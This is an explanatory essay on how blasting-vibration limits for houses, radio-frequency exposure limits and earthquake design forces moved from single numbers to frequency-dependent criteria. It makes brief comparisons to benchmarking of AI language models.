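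Engineers knew about resonance, so they had a physical reason to expect that frequency would matter, and they could find roughly which frequencies mattered by taking measurements on a few dozen houses. AI evaluators have no comparable theory of which conditions affect a language model's results, so they have to find those conditions by testing, and a curve that fits one model may not fit the next.

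### Three sets of data and one limit

Early rules used different physical quantities. In 1942, the Bureau judged vibration by acceleration and expected no damage below 0.1 g, a tenth of the acceleration due to gravity. Pennsylvania later adopted a displacement limit of 0.03 inches. New Jersey and Massachusetts used the Energy Ratio, the square of the acceleration divided by the square of the frequency, which depends only on velocity. When these limits are converted to velocity, the quantity each one uses determines how it varies with frequency.

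| Early limit | Equivalent velocity at 10 hertz | Equivalent velocity at 40 hertz |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration of 0.1 g | 0.6 in/s | 0.15 in/s |
| Energy Ratio of 1.0 | 1.9 in/s | 1.9 in/s |
| Displacement of 0.03 inches | 1.9 in/s | 7.5 in/s |

Pennsylvania's limit was the same as New Jersey's for a 10-hertz vibration and four times as lenient for a 40-hertz one.

The Bureau began a new investigation in 1958. Nicholls, Johnson and Duvall, in *Blasting Vibrations and Their Effects on Structures*, the Bureau's Bulletin 656 of 1971, explain that collecting enough new damage data would have been slow and expensive. The Bureau therefore tried to pool the results of three published studies:

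- Bureau researchers had struggled in the 1930s to find houses that they could damage with explosives. They mostly shook buildings with a motor-driven machine instead, at 4 to 40 hertz.
- A Swedish team had recorded blasts in Stockholm, where both the charges and the buildings stood in rock. The engineers accepted minor damage that they could repair at moderate cost. The frequencies ranged from about 50 to 500 hertz.
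- A Canadian team had set off charges closer and closer to six houses that were due for removal. The frequencies were below about 30 hertz.

The Bureau's early tests had even suggested that shaking a building at resonance was no more destructive than shaking it at other frequencies.

Nicholls and colleagues plotted the displacement in each case of damage against the vibration frequency, both on logarithmic scales. If damage always began at the same displacement, the points would lie along a flat line. A constant velocity would give a line with a slope of −1, since d = v / (2πf), and a constant acceleration would give a slope of −2. For minor damage, such as fine cracks in plaster, the pooled data were compatible with a slope of −1 but not with 0 or −2. The corresponding velocity was 5.4 in/s for minor damage and 7.6 in/s for major damage, such as falling plaster.

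The separate studies agreed less well. For minor damage, the fitted slope was −2 in the Bureau's machine tests and −0.83 in the Canadian ones. Only the Swedish data, taken alone, supported a slope of −1 and ruled out the other two.

The recommended limit of 2 in/s was lower than the vibration in every case of major damage and every case of damage from actual blasting. Five cases of minor damage, all from the machine tests, fell outside the range that the researchers used to set the limit. They discarded one of the five as a probable measurement error.

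Duvall (1962), in *Review Of Criteria For Estimating Damage To Residences From Blasting Vibrations*, had already recommended a limit of 2 in/s, and believed it would hold for many kinds of soil and rock because the data came from many kinds. But a limit that works for the mix of conditions in a dataset may not work equally well in each condition.

### What the pooled data concealed

In *Blast Vibration Damage to Structures*, presented at a conference in 1985, the later Bureau researchers Siskind and Stagg explained that the 2 in/s limit came from subtracting two standard deviations from the 5.4 in/s mean for minor damage. In a normal distribution, about 5% of values lie more than two standard deviations from the mean, counting both sides, so readers inferred a 5% probability of damage at the limit. Siskind and Stagg call this probability "somewhat artificial" because it depended on how much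 high-frequency and low-frequency data happened to be available. The same calculation would have given widely different limits if applied to each kind of data separately.

Suppose, as an invented example, that vibration at 2 in/s cracks the plaster in 9% of houses at low frequencies and 1% at high frequencies. The risk in the pooled data is 5% if half of the data are low-frequency, 7% if three quarters are, and 3% if one quarter is. Each figure is a weighted average, like a benchmark score, and the weights here depend on which studies researchers had published. For a house near a mine where almost every blast produces low-frequency vibration, the risk is close to 9%, which is higher than all three averages.

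The actual mix of high- and low-frequency cases was largely accidental. In Siskind and Stagg's count, the Swedish study contributed 32 cases of minor damage, all at 48 hertz or above, and the Bureau's machine tests contributed 34, all at 40 hertz or below.

Nicholls and colleagues write that the scatter in the pooled data was too uneven for them to set the edges of the damage zones statistically, and they describe the 2 in/s limit as a "reasonable separation" between safe and damaging levels. Siskind and Stagg found that the scatter varied with frequency, with damage occurring over a much wider range of velocities at low frequencies than at high ones. They attribute this to resonance and to the strain already present in the walls. They also accept that the 1962 review couldn't have analyzed low and high frequencies separately, because it had only three studies, one of which didn't involve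 blasting.

### The 1980 study

The new evidence came from the Bureau of Mines' *Structure Response and Damage Produced by Ground Vibration From Surface Mine Blasting* (RI 8507, 1980). Researchers measured how 76 homes responded to 219 production blasts and combined the results with damage data from nine other studies, including the original three. Much of the fieldwork took place near large surface coal mines with thick soil, which earlier studies had not covered.

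The researchers counted a crack as blast damage only if inspections immediately before and after a blast showed that it was new or longer, because the number of cracks in the houses grew over time regardless of vibration level. Most of the damage was cosmetic, of the kind that eventually appears in all homes.

The Bureau measured amplification by dividing the motion of the house by the motion of the ground. Whole houses resonated at 4 to 12 hertz, with a typical amplification of 1.5. The middles of walls resonated at 10 to 25 hertz, with a typical amplification of 4. Above 40 hertz, every amplification factor for wood-frame houses was below 1, so the houses moved less than the ground.

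A ground vibration of 1 in/s at 10 hertz could therefore make the frame of a house shake at about 1.5 in/s, and the middle of a wall that resonates at 10 hertz shake at about 4 in/s. The same ground velocity at 50 hertz would shake both at less than 1 in/s.

The first new criterion had two frequency bands and distinguished between two kinds of wall.

| Interior walls | Limit below 40 hertz | Limit above 40 hertz |
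|---|---|---|
| Gypsum board (drywall) | 0.75 in/s | 2.0 in/s |
| Plaster on wood strips | 0.50 in/s | 2.0 in/s |

The evidence for these three numbers differs. The 0.50 in/s limit corresponds to a 5% probability of very superficial cracking in the low-frequency data, and it is roughly the lowest velocity at which researchers had seen damage. For drywall, which is less brittle than plaster, the lowest velocity that extended a crack was 0.79 in/s, but only two studies had examined this material. Above 40 hertz, the 5% level was 3.2 in/s, but the Bureau chose the stricter 2.0 in/s because one case of damage had occurred at 2.2 in/s.

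The low-frequency limits were roughly three to four times stricter than the old limit. *Ground Vibration Effects on Structures* (Siskind, 1998) describes them as the most restrictive limits with a scientific basis for preventing hairline cracks in homes. They assume a house of no more than two storeys on a firm foundation, and vibration that lasts no longer than a second or two.

#### A house built to be damaged

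The Bureau next examined whether many small blasts could together cause damage. It built a wood-frame house at an Indiana coal mine and monitored the house for two years as the mine advanced towards it. During the first 16 months, 645 blasts produced vibrations of up to 0.78 in/s, and researchers found no significant damage that they could link to a particular blast. Cosmetic cracks appeared at the wallboard corners at 0.88 to 1.34 in/s, and reliable signs of masonry cracks appeared at about 3.4 in/s.

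The house also cracked between strong blasts. About 0.3 new cracks appeared per week in inspection periods when no blast exceeded 0.5 in/s. The rate was similar when the strongest blast was between 0.5 and 1.0 in/s, but it rose to 1.0 per week when a blast exceeded 1.0 in/s. These rates exclude corner cracks and the first inspection period, when the new building was still drying. Temperature changes and slamming doors strained the walls as much as a blast of up to 0.5 in/s.

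When researchers shook the house by machine at the equivalent of 0.5 in/s, cosmetic cracks appeared after about 56,000 cycles. Siskind and Stagg equated this to roughly 10,000 blasts of five cycles each, far more than most houses would experience. The results support the drywall limit, but they come from one new house, and there was no matching experiment with old plaster.

### From two bands to a curve

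The two-band criterion corrected the main error of the single limit, but its limit changed abruptly at 40 hertz and was the same for all frequencies below that. The limit at 35 hertz was the same as at 10 hertz, although 35 hertz is well above the resonances of the house and its walls.

Appendix B of RI 8507 contains a smoother alternative, based on both the measured amplification and the damage data and checked against response spectra, a method from earthquake engineering. Above 40 hertz, the limit remains 2.0 in/s. Below that, it falls in proportion to frequency, which is the same as holding the displacement at 0.008 inches. Once the limit reaches 0.75 in/s for drywall or 0.50 in/s for plaster, it stays there as the frequency falls further.

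Rearranging v = 2πfd gives the frequencies where the parts of the curve meet:

f = v / (2πd)

2.0 / (2π × 0.008) = 39.8 hertz

0.75 / (2π × 0.008) = 14.9 hertz

0.50 / (2π × 0.008) = 9.9 hertz

The sloping part therefore runs from about 15 to 40 hertz for drywall and from about 10 to 40 hertz for plaster. Below 4.0 hertz for drywall and 2.7 hertz for plaster, a displacement limit of 0.030 inches applies instead.

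A blast that shakes the ground at 1.0 in/s can now pass or fail depending on its frequency. The table gives the limits under the Bureau's successive criteria. The two-band criterion doesn't assign a frequency of exactly 40 hertz to either band, and the table counts it in the upper one.

| Criterion | Limit at 10 hertz | Limit at 35 hertz | Limit at 40 hertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single limit | 2.0 in/s | 2.0 in/s | 2.0 in/s |
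| Two bands, drywall | 0.75 in/s | 0.75 in/s | 2.0 in/s |
| Two bands, plaster | 0.50 in/s | 0.50 in/s | 2.0 in/s |
| Appendix B, drywall | 0.75 in/s | 1.76 in/s | 2.0 in/s |
| Appendix B, plaster | 0.50 in/s | 1.76 in/s | 2.0 in/s |

The old limit allows the blast at every frequency. Both new criteria allow it at 40 hertz and forbid it at 10 hertz, where it is a third above the limit for drywall and twice the limit for plaster. They give different results only at 35 hertz, where a mine would have to reduce the blast under the two-band criterion, but the blast is well below the limit set by the curve.

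The ends of the curve are based on less data than the middle. *Drawbacks of Blast Vibration Regulations* (Svinkin, 2003) cites a warning from Dowding, who co-wrote RI 8507, that the study included no direct measurements of blasts with a dominant frequency below 5 hertz and very few construction blasts above 40 hertz.

The curve is also harder to use. Under the old limit, an operator needed only the highest velocity. The curve requires the frequency as well, and a real blast contains several frequencies at once. Even the two-band criterion requires analyzing every peak in the frequency spectrum that is at least half as large as the main one. Siskind and Stagg expected the complex measurements to make the curve impractical in many situations.

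The curve is still used despite this concern. The *College Hill Vibration Data Report* from EWEB, an Oregon utility, applies a frequency-based graph from NFPA 495, an explosives safety code updated in 2023. The graph still has the Bureau's title, "Alternative Blasting Level Criteria".

### The federal coal-mining rules

The Office of Surface Mining adopted a modified version of the curve in its 1983 rules for surface coal mines (30 CFR 816.67). The federal chart limits displacement to 0.03 inches at the lowest frequencies, then velocity to 0.75 in/s up to about 12 hertz, then displacement to 0.01 inches up to about 30 hertz, and velocity to 2.0 in/s above that.

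The federal chart is more lenient than Appendix B in two ways. It uses 0.01 inches instead of 0.008 for the sloping part, so it allows 1.26 in/s at 20 hertz where Appendix B allows 1.01. It also has no separate line for plaster, so at 10 hertz it allows 0.75 in/s for an old house with plaster walls, 50% more than the Bureau recommended.

The chart is one of four alternatives for mines in the Virginia Administrative Code, which has the same structure as the federal section. The others are fixed velocity limits, a scaled-distance equation, and a limit that the regulator sets. The fixed limits depend on the distance between the blast and the house: 1.25 in/s up to 300 feet, 1.00 in/s from there to 5,000 feet, and 0.75 in/s beyond.

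Distance is a rough substitute for frequency because low frequencies tend to dominate far from a blast. Using distance saves the operator from analysing the frequency, but a vibration can meet the distance-based limit and exceed the chart's, or the reverse. At a house 1,000 feet away, a 1.0 in/s vibration at 10 hertz meets the distance-based limit but exceeds the chart's. At 6,000 feet, a 1.0 in/s vibration at 40 hertz would exceed the distance-based limit but meet the chart's.

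The scaled-distance option doesn't require a seismograph. Scaled distance is the distance to the house divided by the square root of the weight of explosive that goes off at one time. Large blasts consist of many charges that fire a few milliseconds apart, so the calculation uses only the weight of the heaviest group that fires within one interval. Bulletin 656 recommended a scaled distance of at least 50, with distance in feet and weight in pounds. To follow that recommendation, an operator who fires 400 pounds at a time would have to stay at least 50 × √400 = 1,000 feet from the nearest house.

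This method works less well where the ground vibrates mainly at low frequencies. Siskind and Crum (1990), in *Delay timing and geological influences on low-frequency vibrations from blasting*, studied nine sites at Indiana coal mines, some above abandoned workings and some on thick layers of loose soil. Ordinary blasts generally produced two to three times as much vibration as single charges of the same weight per interval, and at most sites the difference grew with distance. The likely reason is that an interval of 8 milliseconds is too short to separate low-frequency waves. One cycle at 10 hertz lasts 100 milliseconds, so the waves from successive charges overlap and add up, although the formula counts the charges separately.

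Most of the sites had vibrations of 6 to 10 hertz, and several had vibrations of 3 to 5 hertz at around 2,000 feet or more. The chart has the least data at these very low frequencies. But the velocities at those distances were generally below 0.1 in/s, far less than any of the limits.

#### The petition of 1989

Shirley Zell and John Albrecht, residents of Clinton, Indiana, petitioned the Office of Surface Mining in November 1989 to change the rules, and submitted a corrected version that December. They wanted a general cap of 0.5 in/s, an additional low-frequency limit of 0.5 in/s for older buildings, and an end to the use of scaled distance without a seismograph. They also wanted mines to offer pre-blast inspections to residents within one mile instead of half a mile.

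The petitioners argued that the rules relied on high-frequency data from undisturbed ground and ignored newer blasting methods. The first claim doesn't fairly describe RI 8507, which included many low-frequency measurements near coal mines. Their request about older buildings had better support, because 0.5 in/s was the Bureau's own value for plaster walls. Siskind and Crum's results also give some support to their request about scaled distance.

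The Office of Surface Mining denied the petition in November 1991. In *Surface Coal Mining and Reclamation Operations, Permanent Regulatory Program* (1991), the agency accepted that homes outside the mines had suffered damage but found no proof that blasting within the limits had caused it. The agency had spent $1.4 million on blasting research since 1977, and almost half of the studies had begun since 1989 to investigate claims from two Indiana communities. The agency also pointed out that weather, geology and building type vary from site to site, and that state regulators already had to lower the limits wherever necessary to prevent damage.

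The decision placed the burden of proof on the petitioners. Where houses crack for many reasons, failing to find a link between blasting and damage is weaker evidence than a direct test would be. The agency's preference for local limits is more persuasive, since a stricter national limit would also have applied to mines whose vibrations posed no such risk. However, local limits protect residents only if the regulator recognises which sites are unusual, and a mine that uses scaled distance may have no vibration records to show that its site is one of them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Use of explosives* allows regulators to require seismic monitoring but doesn't oblige them to.

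Research on the Indiana complaints continued. *Frequency Analysis and the Use of Response Spectra for Blast Vibration Assessment* (Siskind, 1996) reports that the Bureau's work for the agency from 1989 to 1994 included a review of whether the 1980 criteria were adequate.

### Damage and annoyance

People can feel vibrations far below the level that damages a house. In RI 8507, the Bureau estimated that 5 to 10% of neighbours would find 0.5 to 0.75 in/s unacceptable, and noted that rattling walls and the pressure wave in the air make the reaction worse.

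The shape of the Appendix B curve may also make it a poor guide to annoyance. The curve allows higher velocities as the frequency rises from 10 to 40 hertz because the response of the whole house falls steadily over that range, but the response of the middles of walls falls much more slowly. Siskind and Stagg therefore expected vibrations of 20 to 35 hertz to be relatively annoying if mines used the full allowance. A mine that raised the frequency of its vibrations from 10 to 30 hertz and their velocity to the new limit could reduce the risk of cracks and still receive more complaints.

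Svinkin reports that the limits in a German standard, DIN 4150, are much lower than the American ones because they aim to minimise how much people notice vibration and complain about it. The higher American limits therefore don't imply that American houses are sturdier.

### Measuring the house instead of the ground

Svinkin, a vibration consultant, objects to limits on ground vibration in general. The Bureau derived its criteria from one- and two-storey houses near mines, and he argues that regulators shouldn't apply them to tall buildings, underground structures or sensitive equipment, which respond differently to the same ground motion. When a heavy weight fell near one building, he measured an instrument cabinet inside moving three times as far as the ground, at a sixth of the frequency.

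RI 8507 set different limits for drywall and plaster, so his further claim that it makes no distinction for the type, age or stress history of a structure is overstated. But those two kinds of wall cover only a small part of the variation between buildings.

A more troubling case, which he takes from Quesne (2001), involves houses between one and four miles from a blasting site. They had numerous cracks, although the ground vibration was below 0.5 in/s. The walls moved four to nine times as fast as the ground, compared with the Bureau's typical factor of 4. If the ground velocity was just under 0.5 in/s, the walls could have reached 2 to 4.5 in/s. The cracks would count firmly against the limit only if they passed the Bureau's own test, which requires inspections right before and after a blast.

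Svinkin's solution is to put the sensor on the structure and apply a limit of 2 in/s at every frequency. The limit is a single number again, but the measurement still reflects the effect of frequency because it captures the structure's actual response, which no longer has to be predicted from a chart. For example, the measured velocity will be high if a house amplifies a 10-hertz vibration and low if it hardly responds to one at 50 hertz.

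Svinkin argues that existing limits already imply about 2 in/s in the structure. If the ground moves at 0.75 in/s and a house amplifies the motion by a factor of 2 to 4.5, the house moves at 1.5 to 3.4 in/s. The top of this range is well above his limit, so the two rules aren't equivalent. His rule would allow a ground velocity of 1.0 in/s at a house that doubles the motion, more than the federal chart allows at resonance, but only 0.44 in/s at a house with an amplification of 4.5. This would protect the most responsive houses better, provided that 2 in/s is the right limit for them. Svinkin supports the figure with a Russian range from the 1940s of about 1.2 to 2.0 in/s for structures, but the Bureau's damage records mostly contain ground velocities, so they aren't a direct test of it.

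The result would also depend on where the sensor is. With the Bureau's typical amplification factors, a ground velocity of 0.75 in/s at resonance becomes about 1.1 in/s in the house's frame and 3.0 in/s in the middle of a wall. The same blast would pass with a sensor on the frame and fail with one on the wall, so a rule of this kind has to specify the sensor's position as well as the limit.

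## How radio exposure and earthquake design limits came to depend on frequency

Strong radio waves can heat the human body, and earthquakes shake buildings from side to side. The first rules for both hazards used a single number for every frequency. Engineers replaced these numbers with limits that vary with frequency once they could calculate how strongly a body or building responds at each frequency.

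The blasting criteria rest mainly on records of cracked walls, but the later radio and earthquake rules start from an inner quantity, which describes what happens inside the body or the building and is close to the cause of harm. If the inner quantity rises in proportion to the outside level, then

permitted outside level = inner limit / inner quantity per unit of outside level

The limit on the effect inside a body or building can be the same at every frequency. But the same outside level produces a different effect inside at different frequencies, so the permitted outside level also changes with frequency.

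### One limit for all radio frequencies

For more than 20 years, the United States and many other countries limited radio exposure to a power density of 10 milliwatts per square centimetre (mW/cm²), averaged over any six minutes. Power density is the power that passes through each square centimetre of a surface facing the source. Mitchell writes in *Radiofrequency Radiation*, a chapter of a 1986 US Air Force handbook, that people generally thought this limit included a safety factor of 10.

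Power density describes the wave outside the body, but heating depends on the specific absorption rate (SAR), the power that each kilogram of tissue absorbs, in watts per kilogram (W/kg). A 70 kg person who absorbs 28 watts has an average SAR of 0.4 W/kg. According to the Health Council of the Netherlands' *Radiofrequency electromagnetic fields* (1997), SAR is the appropriate measure from about 100 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, where the body's tolerance of heat is the limiting factor.

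### Resonance in the human body

A standing person absorbs radio waves somewhat as an antenna does. Absorption is highest when the wave's electric field is parallel to the body and the body's length is about 0.4 times the wavelength. The wavelength in metres is about 300 divided by the frequency in megahertz (MHz, millions of cycles per second), so a person of height h metres absorbs most at

f = 0.4 × 300 / h = 120 / h

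This gives 69 MHz for a height of 1.75 metres and 162 MHz for a one-year-old 0.74 metres long. An adult standing on a conducting surface absorbs most at about 35 MHz, because the surface makes the body act as if it were longer.

These figures come mainly from the *Radiofrequency Radiation Dosimetry Handbook* (Durney, Massoudi and Iskander, 1986), which contains Mitchell's chapter. The handbook gives an average man's SAR as 0.24 W/kg in a 70 MHz wave of 1 mW/cm², so a 70-kilogram man absorbs 16.8 watts. Its model of his body has an outline of about 3,800 square centimetres, on which only 3.8 watts fall. The body absorbs about 4.4 times that power because, near resonance, it also draws energy from the parts of the wave that pass beside it.

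Absorption is proportional to the square of the frequency well below resonance. Durney and colleagues explain that it falls roughly in proportion to 1/f above resonance.

### The 1982 limits

In 1982, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates voluntary standards, published limits that vary with frequency. Its committee had reviewed the biological research and concluded that harmful effects begin above a whole-body SAR of 4 W/kg. It divided this threshold by a safety factor of 10 to set a whole-body SAR limit of 0.4 W/kg. According to *Synopsis of IEEE Std C95.1-2019* (2019), a summary of the current version of the standard, the 4 W/kg threshold comes from experiments in which exposure disrupted the behaviour of laboratory animals, including primates.

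The committee needed SAR to apply animal results to people. Most of the experiments used mice and rats, whose small bodies resonate at much higher frequencies than a person's. For example, a 420-gram rat exposed to 25 mW/cm² at 400 MHz has an SAR of 11 W/kg. A man would need 100 mW/cm² at 51 MHz to reach the same SAR.

The same figures show how much SAR the old limit of 10 mW/cm² had allowed in an average man.

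| Frequency | SAR at 1 mW/cm² | SAR at the old limit | Factor below 4 W/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 MHz | 0.11 W/kg | 1.1 W/kg | 3.6 |
| 70 MHz | 0.24 W/kg | 2.4 W/kg | 1.7 |
| 1,000 MHz (estimate) | 0.017 W/kg | 0.17 W/kg | 24 |

The last row extends the 1/f rule from 70 MHz into the microwave range, where it is only a rough guide. As a check, Mitchell's chapter states that adults absorb no more than 0.4 W/kg at 10 mW/cm² and frequencies above 1,000 MHz. The supposed safety factor of 10 therefore existed for microwaves, but near resonance the real factor was less than 2.

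ANSI based the shape of its new limits on calculated absorption curves for people weighing 10, 32 and 70 kilograms. In the table, f is the frequency in MHz.

| Frequency | Limit in 1982 (mW/cm²) |
|---|---|
| 0.3 to 3 MHz | 100 |
| 3 to 30 MHz | 900 / f² |
| 30 to 300 MHz | 1.0 |
| 300 to 1,500 MHz | f / 300 |
| 1,500 to 100,000 MHz | 5.0 |

As frequency increases from 3 to 30 MHz, absorption rises about a hundredfold and the limit falls by the same factor. From 300 to 1,500 MHz, absorption falls and the limit rises. Between 30 and 300 MHz, the limit stays at 1.0 mW/cm² to cover people who resonate at different frequencies, from an adult on a conducting surface to a small child. Even at 70 MHz, an average man could be exposed to 1.7 mW/cm² (0.4 / 0.24) and stay within 0.4 W/kg, but the limit is lower because it also has to protect smaller people.

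The new limit equals the old one at about 9.5 MHz, where 900 / f² = 10. Below that frequency, the new standard allowed more exposure, up to ten times as much. ANSI capped the limit at 100 mW/cm² because strong fields at low frequencies can cause shocks and burns even when the body absorbs little energy. Mitchell calls this cap arbitrary.

The change came from animal experiments and calculations of absorption, not from a disaster. Much of this work was done after public fear of radio waves had led to more research. The handbook grew out of conversations in the early 1970s between Curtis Johnson of the University of Utah and two Air Force scientists, according to its *Acknowledgements*, and the Air Force paid for all four editions. The first standard in the series came out in 1966, and the frequency-dependent one followed sixteen years later.

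The calculations assume a person who stands upright for six minutes in a uniform wave at the worst frequency and angle. Mitchell points out that this rarely if ever happens, and that stooping or squatting greatly reduces absorption. The limits are still based on this worst case because nobody can control how passers-by stand.

### Workers and the public

The 1982 standard applied the same limits to workers and everyone else, but other organisations soon distinguished between them. In May 1983, the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists published limits for workplaces only. It kept the inner limit of 0.4 W/kg but assumed that no children would be present, so it could allow 10 mW/cm² above 1,000 MHz. This returned the outside limit for microwaves to its value before 1982, but the limit now had a stated reason and applied to a defined group of people.

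Two months later, the International Radiation Protection Association approved interim guidelines with inner limits of 0.4 W/kg for workers and 0.08 W/kg for the public. From 10 to 400 MHz, the corresponding outside limits were 1 mW/cm² for workers and 0.2 mW/cm² for the public. The next edition of the American standard also adopted two tiers. The standard's committee approved that edition in 1991, and IEEE (1992), the engineers' institute that now issues the standard, published it the following April.

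The current edition, from 2019, calls the two settings restricted and unrestricted environments. People may enter a restricted environment only under a safety programme, whose training and other precautions provide part of the protection. The limits in unrestricted environments are five times lower because the public has no such programme.

*Synopsis of IEEE Std C95.1-2019* distinguishes between dosimetric reference limits, which apply inside the body, and exposure reference levels, which apply outside it. The committee derives the exposure reference levels from the dosimetric limits because levels outside the body are much easier to measure. A site may exceed an exposure reference level if its operator can show that exposure stays within the dosimetric limit, so exceeding the level doesn't prove that the exposure is unsafe.

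Much of the 1982 calculation is still used. The 4 W/kg threshold is unchanged, and the whole-body limits for the public in *IEEE and FCC Standards For Exposure In Unrestricted Environments* (2025) are exactly a fifth of the 1982 values from 3 to 100 MHz. Between 30 and 100 MHz, the limit is now 0.2 mW/cm², which is 2% of the original 10 mW/cm² limit. The averaging time for whole-body exposure has increased from 6 to 30 minutes.

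### Where a single inner limit works

*Limit values for health effects upon exposure to electromagnetic fields*, from Norway's labour inspectorate, Arbeidstilsynet, sets a single whole-body SAR limit of 0.4 W/kg for workplace exposure at all frequencies from 100 kilohertz to 6 gigahertz. The highest frequency in this range is 60,000 times the lowest, but one limit is enough because SAR already accounts for how absorption changes with frequency. A single number can work well if it measures something close to the cause of harm, but nobody has established such a quantity for AI systems.

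The quantity being limited also has to match the kind of harm. At low frequencies, electric fields inside the body can stimulate nerves and muscles before they cause much heating, so the 2019 standard limits the internal field there. Between 100 kilohertz and 5 megahertz, it limits both the internal field and heating. Above 6 gigahertz, waves hardly penetrate the skin. A whole-body average would include many kilograms of tissue that absorb almost nothing, so the standard limits the power that enters each square centimetre of the body's surface.

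Whole-body SAR is an average, and some parts of the body absorb far more than others. In the animal experiments, the most heavily exposed spots absorbed 10 to 20 times the average. In 1982, ANSI therefore added a second limit, 8 W/kg in any gram of tissue. Exposure had to meet both limits, so a low average could not make up for a spot above 8 W/kg.

Guidelines based on the same measure of absorption can still set different limits. Mitchell explains that the American and international guidelines all assumed a threshold of 4 W/kg and differed mainly in how cautious they were. Limits elsewhere differed much more. In a comparison from National Academies Press, the limit on the electric field from 0.3 to 3 MHz is 632 volts per metre for the United States and 15 for the former Soviet Union. Because power density is proportional to the square of the field, the American limit allowed almost 1,800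 times the power density. Physics determines how absorption varies with frequency, but people have to decide which effects count as harm and how large a safety factor to use.

### The 10% rule for buildings

Earthquake engineers also began with a single number, in a design rule that followed the earthquake that destroyed Messina, Italy, in 1908. Fajfar (2017), in *Analysis in seismic provisions for buildings*, reports that a committee of nine practising engineers and five professors studied three timber-framed buildings that had survived with little or no damage. In 1909, the committee recommended that the first storey of a new building should resist a sideways force of one twelfth of the weight above it, and the second and third storeys one eighth.

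The ratio between the sideways force and the weight is the seismic coefficient. Force is mass times acceleration, and weight is mass times the acceleration due to gravity, g, so

sideways force / weight = acceleration of the building / g

A coefficient of 0.1, or 10%, therefore corresponds to a sideways acceleration of 0.1 g.

Japan adopted 10% in 1924, the year after the Great Kanto earthquake. Engineers had estimated the peak ground acceleration in Tokyo at 0.3 g from an incomplete record and divided that estimate by 3, because the design rules already required materials to be about three times as strong as necessary. In California, the first mandatory rules followed the Long Beach earthquake of 1933 and ranged from 2% to 10%.

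The American engineer John Freeman traced the 10% rule to its origins in 1930 and called it "a product, not of the seismometer, but of the 'guessometer'". The first records of strong ground motion came three years later, from Long Beach. For a while, measured peaks stayed close to 0.1 g, which seemed to support the rule. In 1940, however, an instrument at El Centro, California, recorded more than 0.3 g. The San Fernando earthquake of 1971 produced a peak three times as high as most engineers had thought possible.

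### Natural periods and response spectra

The 10% rule treats every building as rigid, moving exactly with the ground. A real building sways, and its natural period, T, is the time it takes to sway back and forth once when nothing is driving it. The period is 1 divided by the natural frequency. The houses in the blasting studies, which resonated at 4 to 12 hertz, had periods between 0.08 and 0.25 seconds. Tall buildings can have periods of several seconds.

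A response spectrum shows how strongly buildings with different natural periods would respond to the same earthquake. To calculate one, an engineer models a building as a single weight on a flexible column, applies a recorded ground motion to the base, and notes the weight's largest acceleration. The engineer then repeats the calculation for columns with other natural periods and plots the peak acceleration for each period.

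The spectrum therefore has the same role as the absorption curve for radio waves, but engineers use it in the opposite direction. Because they cannot limit the strength of an earthquake, they start with the expected shaking and calculate how strong a building must be.

The early engineers knew that periods mattered. Arturo Danusso, who studied the Messina earthquake, proposed a dynamic calculation, but the committee considered a fixed force more practical. In 1930, Freeman reported that leading Japanese engineers aimed for building periods of 0.5 to 0.6 seconds because they believed that the most destructive ground motion had periods of 1 to 1.5 seconds. They were right to avoid resonance, but they had no measurements to work from, and Fajfar points out that the response is usually larger at 0.5 to 0.6 seconds than at the longer periods they were avoiding.

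The idea of response spectra dates from the early 1930s, but engineers could make little practical use of them for over 30 years. They had too few records, and the calculations were almost impossible without computers.

### The 1959 formula

Building codes began to account for the period before good spectra were available. In 1943, Los Angeles reduced the coefficient for buildings with more storeys, and in 1956, 47 years after the Italian rule, San Francisco used the period itself. Japan's coefficient did not depend on the period until 1981.

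In 1959, the Structural Engineers Association of California published an influential model code. Villaverde and Portillo (2004), in *Problems Associated with Current Overly Prescriptive Seismic Codes*, give its formula for the total sideways force at the base of a building:

V = KCW

C = 0.05 / ∛T

W is the building's weight, C is the seismic coefficient and T is the natural period in seconds. K depends on the type of structure. By Fajfar's account, it ranged from 0.67 for certain frames, which can bend a long way before they fail, to 1.33 for buildings that rely on stiff walls. With K = 1, the formula gives:

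- for T = 0.1 seconds, C = 0.05 / 0.464 = 0.108
- for T = 1 second, C = 0.05 / 1 = 0.050
- for T = 3 seconds, C = 0.05 / 1.442 = 0.035

The formula gives exactly 10% at a period of 0.125 seconds, so stiff buildings kept the old value, while a building with a period of 3 seconds needed only about a third of that strength. *Seismic Design Value Maps* (Hamburger, 2016) likewise describes how engineers at that time adjusted the 10% rule for flexible structures without much science behind the overall level of force.

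### The modern design spectrum

In 1978, a group of American experts published tentative provisions, known as ATC 3-06, that became the basis for most later codes. These provisions used separate maps for the response of stiff buildings and for the response at a period of 1 second. Modern American codes still build their design spectrum from two such values. After adjusting them for the type of soil, the engineer has a short-period response, S_DS, and a 1-second response, S_D1. The main part of the spectrum is then

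response = S_DS for periods up to S_D1 / S_DS

response = S_D1 / T for longer periods

The first line is the flat top of the spectrum and the second is the falling branch. For the stiffest buildings, the full spectrum slopes down towards the ground's acceleration, because these buildings hardly sway. For very tall buildings, it eventually falls as 1/T².

Suppose that S_DS is 1.0 g and S_D1 is 0.5 g at some site. The flat top then ends at 0.5 seconds.

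| Natural period | 1959 coefficient, K = 1 | Modern response in the example | Tolerable shaking for a building that can withstand 0.5 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.108 | 1.00 g | 0.5 times the example |
| 1 second | 0.050 | 0.50 g | 1.0 times the example |
| 3 seconds | 0.035 | 0.17 g | 3.0 times the example |

The last column shows the permitted outside levels calculated with the formula. With the same inner limit of 0.5 g, the 3-second building can tolerate six times as much shaking as the 0.1-second one.

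On the falling branch, the peak velocity is the same for all buildings. For a smooth back-and-forth motion with period T, the peak acceleration is 2π / T times the peak velocity, so if the peak velocity is constant, the acceleration falls as 1/T. In the example, the peak velocity is about 0.78 metres per second at periods of both 1 and 3 seconds. Between those two periods, the cube root in the 1959 formula reduces the coefficient by 31%, compared with 67% on the modern branch.

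### Why 10% could survive stronger earthquakes

The response of 1.0 g in the example is ten times the old 10% rule, but many buildings designed for about 10% have survived strong earthquakes. They survived because well-designed buildings are usually stronger than the code requires, and their steel can stretch and absorb energy without collapse. Fajfar describes how engineers later used these two effects to justify a number they had originally chosen on other grounds.

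ATC 3-06 introduced a reduction factor, R, to account for them. Engineers calculate the force as if the building stayed elastic and then divide it by R, which ranged from 1.5 to 8. In the example, a stiff building with R = 8 would need a coefficient of 1.0 / 8, or 12.5%.

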